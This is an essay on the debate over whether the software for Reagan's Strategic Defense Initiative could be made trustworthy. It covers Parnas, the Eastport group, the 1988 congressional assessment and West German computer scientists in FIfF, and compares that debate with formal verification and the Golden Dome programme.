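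Testing can sometimes reveal a mistaken requirement, but it takes many tests to establish high reliability. Suppose a government wants 95 per cent confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 per cent of its uses. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of completing *n* independent trials without a failure would be 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which first falls below 5 per cent at 299 trials. The government would therefore need 299 realistic trials in a row without a failure. If it would accept a failure rate of up to 10 per cent, it would need 29.

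SDI could not have had such trials at full scale. Simulated attacks could replace them only to the extent that the simulations resembled a real attack, which the enemy would plan. Strictly speaking, the count of trials would also have to restart whenever programmers changed the software.

### The defenders' case

SDI's planners knew that the software would be difficult. In 1983 a team under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, studied whether a missile defence was feasible. The *Summary and Conclusions of the Defensive Technologies Study* lists battle management, communications and data processing among its six subjects. Brockway McMillan chaired the panel on computing, whose volume came out in unclassified form in early 1984. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study for the US Congress, quotes the volume's first conclusion, that the software would be far more complex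 and difficult than anything civilian or military programmers had yet produced. McMillan's panel wanted more work on programming tools, simulation and algorithms, and wanted engineers to design the battle management together with the rest of the system rather than add it at the end.

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, agreed with him that the software would certainly contain errors and that nobody could test the whole system short of a war. It also did not expect artificial intelligence, automatic programming or formal verification to be enough. But it concluded that technology that could be developed within several years would make the software feasible, provided that SDI chose the right design.

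The contractors whose plans the group saw had begun with sensors and weapons, and treated battle management as an extra costing less than 5 per cent of the total. The group wanted a design whose software people could write and test, even if it used the weapons less efficiently. Small clusters of battle stations would fight largely on their own and exchange information when they could. Some would waste shots on the same target, but the group estimated that this would reduce the system's performance by only about 20 per cent. In return, engineers could test a small part and infer how the whole would behave. The armed forces already judged their nuclear missiles this way. If one type hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about the same proportion in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's.

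This is a good answer to the problem of the 299 trials if the battle stations fail independently, but they would run many of the same programs. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a copy of a faulty program fails under the same conditions as the original, so a decoy that fooled one station might fool them all. It added that nobody had made available the analysis behind the figure of 20 per cent. Parnas complained that the panel included no one who had built real battle-management software and that every member stood to profit if SDI continued. This may be a reason to read the panel's conclusions warily, but it does not refute the proposed design.

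The Eastport group, which also defended SDI, expected the first version to stop enough warheads to make Soviet planners unsure whether an attack would succeed, but did not expect it to be nearly perfect. The SDI Organization, the Pentagon office in charge, maintained that neither it nor Reagan had ever aimed at a leakproof shield. Frederick Brooks, who had written a famous book on why large software projects go wrong, told a Senate subcommittee that he saw no reason why existing software engineering could not produce what SDI required.

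Parnas (1986), in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, replied that an untrustworthy shield would not allow the United States to abandon deterrence, so it could not fulfil Reagan's aim of ending the fear of nuclear weapons. A shield with an even chance of working might well deter an attacker, but no president would scrap the country's missiles because of it. The argument from deterrence is sound, but it supports only a more modest programme than the one Reagan described in 1983.

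### The 1988 assessment

Congress had asked its Office of Technology Assessment to examine the software as part of a wider study of SDI. The office's advisers included Parnas, the Eastport member Charles Seitz and the SDI Organization's chief scientist. The office concluded that there was "a significant probability" of a catastrophic failure the first time the shield was used in a real war. It defined a catastrophic failure as the system achieving a tenth or less of what its owners expected, for example stopping 1,000 warheads instead of 10,000. The software might not even pass the more realistic peacetime tests.

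The office gave no figure for the probability because it found no adequate way to measure how dependable such software would be. It compared SDI with large systems that people already trusted. Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive at AT&T Bell Laboratories, had told the Senate that the public telephone network was the most relevant example. But engineers who designed and maintained Bell's switching systems wrote to Congress that new equipment rarely worked reliably at first, and that new software contained about one error in every thousand lines. At that rate, ten million lines would go into service with about 10,000 errors. Most might be harmless, and a telephone company can reroute calls while it repairs the others, but SDI's operators would have to find the dangerous ones before the war.

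The SDI Organization answered that the problems were manageable and that the United States had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Aegis ship-defence system without testing either as a complete system. These precedents are weaker than they look, because Minuteman missiles do not depend on one another in flight and, as the office noted, even Aegis did not have to meet requirements as severe as those of SDI. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, rejected the office's findings in *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*.

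The assessment supports Parnas on testing but is less absolute. Some software developers told the office that the attempt was worth making if the government built the system in stages and was prepared to stop if it could not show the software was trustworthy. The United States never built SDI, so neither view was tested.

### Formal verification and Golden Dome

Some of Parnas's objections are now much weaker. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a computer-checked correctness proof for seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code. AI systems can now write long proofs, and a small, separate program can check every step, so nobody has to trust the AI or read the whole proof. AI systems also write substantial programs from descriptions in ordinary language, which is well beyond what Parnas expected of automatic programming.

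People still have to write the specification. Engineers can state precisely that a weapon must never fire without an authorised command, and a proof can then guarantee that the program obeys this rule as long as the hardware works as assumed. Such a proof would not have covered the faulty chip at NORAD. Engineers cannot specify what every future decoy will look like, and an AI system that learns from examples has the same difficulty, because the enemy will not supply the examples. Formal verification therefore protects better against a shield firing by mistake than against it missing its targets. Even so, it would not necessarily have prevented the false alarm in Kreowski's story, because the system's designers had not foreseen a maintenance test.

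These questions have become practical again with Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Donald Trump announced in 2025, which is also meant to include weapons in space. Nine companies are building its command-and-control network. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome*, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in March 2026 that a live demonstration had shown the network to be "comparable" to existing systems and on course for use by 2028. DefenseScoop reported later that year that the first large-scale tests concentrated on software and command and control. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, told the publication that they were also meant to check new links between sensors and weapons. The programme is therefore testing its software early, as the Eastport group recommended, although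 matching existing systems is still far from being able to stop a large nuclear attack.

Missile-defence software has also now been used in combat, which it had not been in 1985. In a statement to Congress in 2026, Lieutenant General Heath Collins of the US Missile Defense Agency described how one battle-management program connects the Aegis, THAAD and Patriot defence systems. American forces used these defences against Iranian attacks on Israel, including a raid by more than 200 ballistic missiles in October 2024 and attacks in June 2025 and March 2026. Collins said the attacks were defeated, though some missiles got through in 2025 and killed people in Israeli cities. Combat provides much better evidence than a simulation, and programmers could improve the software between raids. But the missiles carried conventional warheads, and a nuclear shield that let through the same proportion would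 have failed to protect the cities.

Unclear requirements are still a problem. In *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, urged the Space Development Agency to be more realistic about the risks in its satellite programme. Golden Dome is expected to rely heavily on the agency's missile-tracking satellites. Space4Peace's *GAO flags risks in Space Development Agency's missile-tracking satellite program* reports that there was confusion from the start about the scope and technical requirements of the ground-system contract. The agency later had to add software work that it had not fully defined when it awarded the contract.

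The Pentagon has cut back the office that independently tests its weapons. The GAO found that this makes troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings, although it did not identify a case in which this had happened, Defense News reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Some engineers want to automate much more. In *Golden Dome will fail without software-defined warfare*, Frigm proposes testing the software in simulation, then with real hardware and finally in live firings. Frigm also proposes eventually using the same simulated environment to train an autonomous "decision engine" for missile defence.

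## FIfF in the scientists' campaign against SDI

FIfF, founded in 1984, was one of the later West German professional peace groups. The physicians founded theirs in 1982, as a section of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, and teachers and psychologists organised in the same year, according to Streibl. In early July 1983 more than 3,000 natural scientists from West Germany and abroad protested against nuclear arms at a congress in Mainz. An association of left-leaning academics started the periodical *Wissenschaft und Frieden* ("Science and Peace") in 1983, and from 1985 representatives of several of the professional groups published it together.

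### What computer scientists added to the physicists' case

Physicists led the argument over SDI. In an article held by the Reagan Library (2025), an early supporter of the programme recalled the Nobel laureate Hans Bethe saying, "I don't think it can be done." In *Space-based Ballistic-Missile Defense*, Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984) concentrated on weapons that would hit missiles while their engines were still burning, because hitting them later was so difficult. In *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, Panofsky (1985) favoured more research within the limits of existing treaties, but considered Reagan's programme too large, too political and dangerous.

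The best-known West German critic was Hans-Peter Dürr, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Physics and Astrophysics in Munich. At a trade union meeting in Düsseldorf in September 1985, he argued that less than 1 per cent of the Soviet warheads aimed at the United States would cause unacceptable damage, so a shield would have to stop more than 99 per cent of them (Dürr 1985, in *Die forschungspolitischen Auswirkungen von SDI*). It would also have to deal with bombers, cruise missiles and submarine-launched missiles.

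Dürr did not doubt that engineers could solve each technical problem, but he expected equally inventive engineers on the other side to counter every solution. If the countermeasure cost less than the defence, the defender would lose the race. He also worried that some mixtures of offensive and defensive weapons might make war more likely during the transition, which he compared to people changing seats in a rocking boat. Even a shield that failed against missiles could be dangerous, because its weapons would probably work much better against satellites.

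Dürr mentioned software only briefly. Battle management would need error-free programs of 10 or even 100 million instructions, he said, and nobody yet knew how to test them. Parnas made this problem central to the case against SDI. Many of the physicists' objections depended on the choice of weapon, and a better laser or a cheaper rocket could weaken them. But every version of SDI would need software to connect its sensors and weapons, so the testing problem would remain whichever weapons the Pentagon chose. The two arguments support each other, since the countermeasures Dürr expected are one reason programmers could not write a trustworthy specification.

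Colonel Claus Richter of the West German armed forces had accepted the point about testing before Parnas resigned. In April 1985 he wrote that battle management was probably the greatest technical challenge in SDI and that nobody could ever test the whole of it. His article opens Richter, Lübkemeier and Risse-Kappen (1985), an issue of a political supplement to the weekly *Das Parlament*. The politicians who opposed SDI were slower to take up the point. *Militarisierung des Weltraums*, a Bundestag motion from that May by the Green members Borgmann, Lange and colleagues (1985), did not include software among the reasons why most natural scientists outside the arms industry rejected the programme. The reasons it listed were cost, the impossibility of a complete shield, the danger to strategic stability and the breach of treaties.

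### What FIfF and its American model did

In October 1985, CPSR and the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a public debate on whether anyone could meet SDI's computing requirements. Parnas and Weizenbaum argued against Danny Cohen and Charles Seitz of the Eastport Study Group.

Physicists at American universities organised a boycott of SDI money, and from 1985 they collected signatures for a pledge neither to seek nor to accept it. The signatories objected on both technical and political grounds, arguing that a shield for the whole population was not feasible and that a lesser one would speed up the arms race. By the middle of 1986 several thousand academics had signed, including more than half the professors in the twenty leading physics departments. They were giving up a real source of income, since the SDI Organization was offering contracts to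 universities. In West Germany the research ministry was funding no projects aimed at SDI in 1985, so most computer scientists there would have given up little income by making a similar promise.

FIfF worked mainly through talks and publications. A team in Kaiserslautern, where Siekmann taught, produced the Rundbrief until 1987, and the association opened an office in Bonn at the start of that year. The reading list for Kreowski's 1986 conference talk also included the article by Bethe and his colleagues, one by Herbert Lin on missile-defence software, and a front-page *Washington Post* report on computer bugs as a fatal flaw in "Star Wars". Reisin and Wilhelm's manuscript on SDI was then unpublished. None of these texts is an association resolution, and they are poor evidence of what most members thought.

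### Grounds for refusal

The critics agreed that computer scientists should stay out of SDI, but for different reasons. Parnas took two months to decide. Sebastian Jekutsch, a FIfF member from Hamburg, remarks in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Software-Qualität* (2008) that a pacifist would presumably have declined at once. Parnas was troubled by the quality of the product. He told his German readers that the Pentagon had presented SDI to him as a way out of the arms race, and he concluded that the software could not deliver this. An engineer in that position has a duty to tell the client and stop taking the money, and Parnas thought the duty extended to the public. In a 1987 speech in Hamburg, which Jekutsch quotes, he advised computer scientists to talk to their neighbours now and then and explain how unreliable such programs are.

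Weizenbaum was more concerned with how researchers avoid asking what their work is for. In the Karlsruhe lecture reprinted by Ullrich and colleagues, he described a doctoral student who wanted to build a system that a child could talk to. The child would tell a kitten on the screen to give its ball to a bear, and the kitten would obey. Weizenbaum then described a military version, in which a pilot tells an on-board assistant to destroy any enemy tanks it finds without bothering him again. The Pentagon was funding research on such an assistant under its Strategic Computing Initiative, which was separate from SDI.

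The student might object that he could not know how others would use his results. Weizenbaum answered that armed forces use every technical result they can, so anyone who claimed that a particular result was safe from them had to prove it. He asked his colleagues to imagine doing with their own hands what their work made possible, and to stop that work if they could not. He was willing to argue with someone who believed that only such terrible weapons kept the peace. He did not expect a general strike of scientists, but he hoped to encourage people who already had doubts, because he believed that courage spreads from person to person, as fear does.

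Kreowski doubted that computer scientists could retreat to a peaceful part of their field. He called the field "zivilitärisch", a blend of the German words for civilian and military. He conceded that only a fairly small share of research was directly for weapons, but said the military was the customer with the most money and the most interest in untested ideas. It presented its own developments, such as the programming language Ada, as tools for everyone, and more specialists learned to use them. It also copied civilian projects, such as Japan's plan for a new generation of computers. Researchers in robotics or image processing described their problems in harmless terms, but the first use of a breakthrough would almost certainly be military.

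He also suggested why warnings about computer errors had so little effect. People accept that cars crash and ships sink, and they keep using them. But a new technology that voters could still reject has to appear faultless, and he thought this was why advocates of such technologies had blamed human error for Challenger and Chernobyl.

He concluded that computer science itself had to disarm. He thought the surest way was to remove the economic and social conditions that make war possible, but in the meantime computer scientists should work out what a computer science with no military use would look like. He called this a utopia and left it as a list of questions. They may be unanswerable, since a method for recognising shapes in an image works as well on tanks as on tumours. His diagnosis also suggests that a boycott of SDI would be less effective than it seemed, because the Pentagon could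 buy much of what it needed from people who had never applied for SDI money.

### Would reliable software have made SDI acceptable?

Trustworthy software would have removed Parnas's main reason for refusing to work on SDI but would have weakened Dürr's case very little, since Soviet engineers could still have built countermeasures and the transition would have been just as risky. Kreowski's objection that military computing makes killing easier fits guided missiles better than a shield, which destroys warheads. It applies to SDI only if the shield would help its owner to attack.

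MSZ (1984), the magazine of the far-left Marxistische Gruppe, argued that the more effective the American shield became, the more realistically NATO could threaten the Soviet Union with war, which implies that reliable software would have made SDI worse.

The magazine therefore objected to critics who called the shield unreliable. MSZ's *Verharmlosende Rechtfertigungen, harmlose Vorbehalte* (1986), a review of the *Kursbuch* issue on SDI, argued that the Pentagon was paying for research because technical problems remained unsolved, and that a critic who listed them was helping to solve them. The review cited one of the issue's contributors, the American computer scientist James Horning, who had attended the SDI computing panel as a guest. Horning wrote that the critics served as an unpaid "red team", a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses.

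The objection is a good one against critics who complain only of faults that engineers can repair. It is weaker against Parnas, who argued that the main faults lay in the task itself, because the enemy would decide what the software had to cope with and only a war could test it. More research would change neither fact. Another contributor, the computer scientist Bernd Mahr, was more vulnerable to the objection. According to the magazine's mocking account, Mahr held that a scientist should never call a goal impossible in principle. He instead offered a "pragmatic" no, based on the lack of realistic tests, and admitted that he could not prove even that.

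Hans Rühle, the head of planning at the West German defence ministry, attacked Dürr from the opposite direction in the news magazine *Der Spiegel*. MSZ's *Irrwege der SDI-Kritik* quotes his article but shows contempt for both men. Rühle thought it absurd to measure SDI against perfect protection. He argued that if 100 Soviet warheads got through, they could not destroy some 2,000 hardened targets in the United States, and the Americans would retaliate with largely intact forces. Soviet planners would know this, so even a partly effective shield would deter them. He wrote that the Soviet Union would need 400,000 warheads to achieve what 6,000 could do without a shield.

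If every warhead has the same chance of getting through, his figure assumes a shield that stops 98.5 per cent of them, since 6,000 is 1.5 per cent of 400,000. That is close to the standard Rühle had just dismissed. If the shield stopped only half the warheads, the Soviet Union would have to fire 12,000 instead of 6,000. Even this would complicate an attack on missile silos, so the general point still holds. But Dürr was asking whether SDI could protect people, and 100 warheads falling on cities would be a catastrophe whether or not the silos survived.

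Richter's view was close to Rühle's, though he was more open about what it meant for Reagan's promise. According to Richter and colleagues, he argued that an imperfect defence could make nuclear war less likely by making an attack harder to plan. But he called it "geradezu absurd" (downright absurd) to justify SDI with the vision of a world free of nuclear weapons. Other countries had such weapons too, and aircraft and cruise missiles could carry them under the shield.

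### The government's case and the 1986 agreement

Chancellor Helmut Kohl's government was also interested in technology. On 18 April 1985 it set out its conditions for joining the research, and Kohl asked for a free exchange of findings so that technology would not flow in only one direction. In May the government consulted representatives of industry and science, most of whom were open to taking part but wanted more information. The research minister reported this in a June reply to the Greens, printed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Forschungs- und technologiepolitische Aspekte des geplanten amerikanischen SDI-Forschungsprogramms* (1985).

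The Greens had asked what civilians had ever gained from military research. The minister named a machine that breaks up kidney stones, a hingeless helicopter rotor and an efficient oil burner for houses. The government had never compared these gains with their cost and considered such a comparison pointless, because the purpose of military research was defence.

Neither side had good figures for the civilian benefit. Borgmann and colleagues put it at under 10 per cent and accused Lothar Späth, the premier of Baden-Württemberg, of claiming 50. Dürr had seen estimates from 5 to 90 per cent, mostly personal guesses about narrow fields, and knew of no general survey. He thought it more sensible to spend the money directly on what people needed. The United States planned to spend 26 billion dollars on SDI research over five years, which he put at nearly a hundred times the annual budget of the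 Max Planck Society, West Germany's main organisation for basic research.

Some opponents of SDI put their hopes in Eureka, a European programme for civilian technology that France proposed in 1985. Dürr wanted to open it to Eastern Europe. Kreowski suspected that it was SDI under a civilian name and that the armed forces would buy whatever it produced.

In March 1986 Martin Bangemann, the economics minister, signed an agreement in Washington that set the terms on which West German companies could work on SDI. The government contributed no money. According to MSZ's *Nur ein bisschen forschen?* (1986), it presented SDI as mere research that the country must not miss, while the Social Democrats wanted a European programme of the same kind. *Nur ein bisschen forschen?* called both positions a swindle. The contracts that followed were small compared with SDI's budget, but the scientists had failed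 to keep West Germany out of SDI.

### How much the software argument counted

In 1991, President George H. W. Bush reduced SDI's goal to defence against a limited attack. In 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, the Clinton administration renamed the SDI Organization and turned its attention to shorter-range missiles. By then the United States had spent about 30 billion dollars on SDI.

In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society supported the physicists' doubts, finding that it would take at least ten more years of research just to judge whether lasers and particle beams could stop missiles. Cost was a further obstacle, since Congress repeatedly gave the programme less than Reagan asked for. Given these obstacles and the end of the Cold War, little evidence suggests that the software argument stopped SDI. The programmes that replaced it also needed battle-management software,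 so the Pentagon evidently did not regard such software as impossible, though it had chosen the easier task of stopping far fewer missiles.

The argument had more effect on which objections experts took seriously. The historian Rebecca Slayton compares physicists and computer scientists in *Arguments that Count* (2013), a study of American missile defence since the 1950s. Government advisers had known from the start that missile defence would depend on fast computers, but for decades they assessed mainly the radars and missiles, because physics gave them accepted ways to do so. Computer scientists could speak with similar authority about the risk of a catastrophic software failure only after computing had become a science in its own right. By 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment treated that risk, which the Greens' 1985 list had omitted, as one of the main questions about SDI.

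FIfF gave Parnas its honorary prize in 2001, although he had never shared many members' objection to military work. Frieder Nake, a computer scientist at the University of Bremen, gave the speech in his honour and, as quoted in FIfF-Kommunikation, praised him as an example of defending professional responsibility even against political opportunism. At the end of September that year, less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September, Parnas and Kreowski sat on the same panel at FIfF's conference in Bremen. The organisers had retitled the discussion "Informatik und Krieg" ("Computer science and war") at short notice.
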